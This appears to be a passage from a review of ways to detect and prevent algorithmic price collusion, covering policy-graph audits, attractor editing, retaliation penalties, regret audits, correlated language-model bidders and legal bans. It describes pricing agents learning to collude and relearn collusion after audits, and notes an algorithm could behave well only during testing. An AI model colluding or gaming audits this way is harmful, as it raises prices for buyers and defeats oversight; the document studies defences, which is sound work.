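The audit would miss high prices that don't depend on rivals' behaviour. If two sellers always charge 1.77, for example, every state leads directly to the attractor, so the graph looks exactly as it would under competition. The audit would also miss grim trigger, because the monopoly price forms a small separate part of the graph and the measures use only the largest part. However, trained agents rarely learned grim trigger.

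A suspicious graph doesn't prove punishment either. In the most collusive pairs at a discount factor of 0.95, the paths from 223 of the 224 states outside the attractor typically ran through a single state. But this can happen whenever only one or two other states lead directly into the attractor. If agents chose their responses at random, only one state, on average, would lead directly into each of the 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that trained policies look random away from the usual prices, so some bottlenecks may have arisen by chance.

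Eschenbaum and Meylahn recommend the measures only as a first screen and give no cutoff that applies in every market. An auditor must be able to query both policies and confirm that the firms use them, but doesn't need the code, training data or information about demand. Because the auditor needs each policy's response in every state, a small grid and short memory make an agent easier to audit, even if they don't lower its prices.

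### Removing high prices from a policy

An auditor who knows the Nash and monopoly prices can also label the attractors. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou (2026) classifies attractors by price and by how many states lead to them, then studies ways to remove the high-priced ones.

Two anonymous technical disclosures describe similar methods in more detail. *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026) scores each attractor by how far its average price exceeds a threshold, weighted by the share of states that lead to it. If the threshold is a price index of 0.25 and both sellers end at a price of 1.77 (an index of 0.66) from 90 percent of states, that attractor adds (0.66 − 0.25) × 0.9, or about 0.37, to the risk score. This would catch the unconditional high price that the unlabelled graph misses.

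*Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026) then changes the policy as follows:

1. Find an attractor whose price is above the threshold.
2. In each state on it, find the price that would earn the seller the most in a single period.
3. Change the entries in the seller's table so that this price has the highest value, and leave all other entries alone.
4. Map the policy again and repeat until no high-priced attractor remains.

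Suppose both sellers always charge 1.77. The most profitable response for one period is about 1.60, so the edit makes both charge 1.60. Their tables might then send them straight back to 1.77, creating a new cycle with an average price of 1.685. The next edit would make them charge about 1.53 after 1.60. Repeated edits lower prices towards the Nash level, whether the original high price came from retaliation or from ignorance.

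The auditor needs permission to change both firms' tables and enough information about costs and demand to calculate the benchmark prices and best responses. It would also have to be independent of the firms, since they could use each other's policies to coordinate. The edit lasts only while learning is off, because further experience could change the entries again.

### Penalising retaliation during training

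Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, try to stop agents from learning to retaliate in the first place. They subtract a penalty from each agent's profit during training:

adjusted profit = profit − λ × D.

D measures how differently the agent behaves after a rival undercuts than after it cooperates. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each action's probabilities in the two cases. For example, if a seller charges the high price 95 percent of the time after cooperation but only 15 percent after an undercut, D is 0.80. A seller that ignores undercuts has a D of zero and incurs no penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

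In the standard test market, a penalty with λ = 0.05 had almost no effect, and λ = 0.1 reduced collusion somewhat. At λ = 0.2, the profit gain fell from 0.88 to 0.003. This threshold makes sense if the penalty is in the same units as profit. A seller earns at most 0.115 more per period under monopoly than under competition, while the penalty for a D of 0.80 is 0.08 per period at λ = 0.1 and 0.16 at λ = 0.2.

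The penalty alone only partly reduced the profit gain, because two sellers that always charge the monopoly price incur no penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore added invented experiences in which the agent undercuts and its rival doesn't respond. These had little effect alone, but together with the penalty they reduced the profit gain almost to zero. This is evidence that rivals' responses help keep prices high, since showing agents that undercutting could be profitable had little effect while real rivals still responded to it.

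The full method also worked with three sellers, in a market where firms choose quantities, and with neural networks, although some of these tests required a larger λ. The mathematical proof covers only two sellers and a large enough λ. It rules out equilibria that rely on punishment, but it doesn't guarantee low prices. In the standard test market, the proof's formula requires λ to exceed about 1 if sellers use grim trigger, and about 30 if their punishment is only just strong enough to deter undercutting. The experiments used a λ of at most 0.5, which is too low for the theorem to apply, so the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

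To use this method, an authority would need control over how every firm trains its agent. The agents must see their rivals' prices, so the method cannot be combined with a ban on such data. Creating the invented experiences also requires knowing what an undercut would earn. The penalty can also discourage useful responses, because a seller that matches a rival's price cut to keep its customers behaves differently after a low price, just as a retaliating seller does.

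### Auditing regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that needs neither the algorithm nor its training data. They consider a seller non-collusive if it comes close to the most profitable response to its market, whatever its rivals do. The audit measures the seller's *calibrated regret*, which is how much more it could have earned per period by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one.

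Suppose two sellers in the standard test market always charge 1.77 and earn 0.321 each. One of them would have earned 0.351 by charging 1.60 instead, so its regret is 0.030 per period. If regret doesn't shrink towards zero over time, the seller fails the audit. It fails whether it charges 1.77 to avoid retaliation or because it has never tried 1.60, so the auditor doesn't have to determine the reason.

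Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price, so it can show regret where a simpler measure shows none. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise buyers who will pay little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret is positive because the seller could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

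The auditor must estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller therefore logs the price it charged, the amount it sold and the probability that its algorithm would choose that price. If the algorithm charges 1.60 in 1 percent of periods, the auditor gives each sale at 1.60 a weight of 100. The original audit required every price to have some chance of being chosen, so a seller had to keep exploring to pass it.

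Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement. For prices the seller never charges, they assume the highest regret compatible with the data, so a seller can't pass by hiding information. The theory still requires a lot of data, and they consider the audit best suited to online markets with frequent sales.

The audit's main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. A price of 1.77 is too high for a seller with a cost of 1 but would be the best response for one with a cost of 1.34, so the seller passes if the auditor accepts costs up to 1.34. A seller charging the monopoly price of 1.925 passes if the auditor accepts costs up to 1.53. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learners, which failed when the auditor knew their costs closely but passed when it allowed a wide range. They propose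 investigating which costs are plausible in the market.

### Agents that share a model

Any audit that looks at one agent at a time can miss coordination between agents. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bid wins. Suppose two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1. The seller receives 2/3 on average if their bids are independent but only 1/2 if their bids always match, even though each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases.

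A test that compares one bidder's prices with a competitive benchmark therefore can't detect the change, however much data it has. Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits may also miss it, because honest bidders make similar mistakes. An auditor would have to compare bidders with each other.

In a test with twenty language models, unexplained differences in bids had a correlation of 0.053 between agents running the same model and almost zero between agents running different models. The shared model therefore created some coordination, but far less than in the example. Coordination this weak would also be hard to detect. In a real auction market for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, ordinary pairs of bidders were so correlated that a screen could flag only correlations above thresholds of 0.50 to 0.81.

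The correlation fell when Xu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. A regulator could set a minimum temperature, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the decline was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues prefer to count the independent decision-makers in a market. In the Ethereum market, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

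### Would firms choose settings that collude?

Most experiments give both sellers the same settings, but real firms would choose their own. If settings that lead to collusion also let rivals exploit the firm using them, competition might eliminate those settings without regulation.

Luo and colleagues tested this by treating the choice of settings as a game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the policies by how well they colluded with their partner and withstood an opponent that tried to exploit them. Each firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and played 10,000 rounds against an agent it hadn't trained with. If prices change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months.

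When both firms had the same costs, it was an equilibrium for both to choose a collusive but exploitable policy that learned quickly. This gave an average profit gain of about 70 percent. Another equilibrium, in which firms chose at random among several types of policy, gave about 50 percent. The language-model agents also had at least one collusive equilibrium, so firms could choose collusive settings out of self-interest, without agreeing to.

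But collusion did not persist when one firm's costs were 20 percent lower, because that firm gained more by competing. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of about 76 percent with a larger cost gap, but they gave both agents the same settings. Luo and colleagues also found less collusion over 3,000 rounds and when agents began with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn. Experiments with identical sellers may therefore exaggerate the risk in markets where firms differ.

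*Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) shows that when two firms choose the parameters of their Q-learners and the algorithms have limited capacity, every equilibrium includes some collusion. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the firms' choice of exploration levels limits how much they collude. Competition between firms can therefore weaken collusion but does not eliminate it, which supports requiring a safeguard rather than leaving the choice to firms.

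### Relearning after a check

An agent that passes an audit may learn to collude later. Eschenbaum and Meylahn acknowledge that testing a frozen policy, one that is no longer being updated, cannot show what the agent would learn later. An authority could require firms to switch off learning after approval, but then their agents could not adapt to changes in costs or demand.

The alternative is to repeat the audit. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that fast learners that reprice every 15 minutes can re-establish collusion in about three months, so a yearly audit would come too late. Hartline and colleagues' method uses data from the market itself, so firms could undergo the audit continuously, but it detects high prices only after buyers have started paying them.

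### Protecting useful cooperation

The same safeguards could stop agents from sharing a resource responsibly. A fisher that holds back could earn more by catching more, so it would fail the regret audit just as a collusive seller does. A penalty on retaliation would also prevent fishers from punishing those who overfish.

Sivachandran and Paleja respond that the designer can choose which behaviour the penalty targets. Their definition of collusion requires harm to a third party, so a designer could penalise agents for retaliating against low prices but not for retaliating against overfishing. This works when the designer knows who is outside the group and what harms them. It is harder when the same behaviour is both useful and harmful, as when fishers use punishment to protect the stock and also to keep newcomers out.

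### Should the law prohibit some pricing algorithms?

Harrington proposes making certain kinds of pricing algorithm illegal in themselves. Hartline and colleagues describe this as a *per se* rule, under which an authority would not have to prove that an algorithm had raised prices. The main argument for the rule is that an authority can inspect an algorithm by examining its code or by feeding it simulated market data and observing how it responds.

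Sethi argues that courts also have a workable remedy. They can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals, but they could order it not to use an anticompetitive algorithm. Such an order would not set the firm's prices, hide public information or discourage useful pricing software.

Hartline and colleagues point out, however, that reviewing code is expensive, risks exposing trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Tests can cover only a small share of possible market conditions, and a firm could design its algorithm to behave well only during testing, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests.

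It is also difficult to decide which algorithms to prohibit. Banning algorithms that can threaten retaliation may not be enough, because a study by Arunachaleswaran, Roth and colleagues found that prices can rise without threats, even when one seller uses an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Aaron Roth concludes that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". Hartline and colleagues reply that the other seller would fail their audit, and that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers pass. This assumes that the auditor knows the sellers' costs well enough.

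A broad ban would also remove algorithms that help firms compete. Hartline and colleagues cite San Francisco's rent law as an example of an outright ban, though it covers only software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. Den Boer and colleagues saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in the original Q-learning results, which weakens the case for banning that type of algorithm.

The evidence favours regulating how an algorithm behaves over banning named types. The same kind of Q-learner can compete or collude depending on its memory, exploration and starting estimates, so an authority can learn little from its name. A behavioural rule would still require judgement, because a seller could pass the regret audit by claiming implausibly high costs. Hartline and colleagues would therefore keep the audit as a fixed legal test but let authorities investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.
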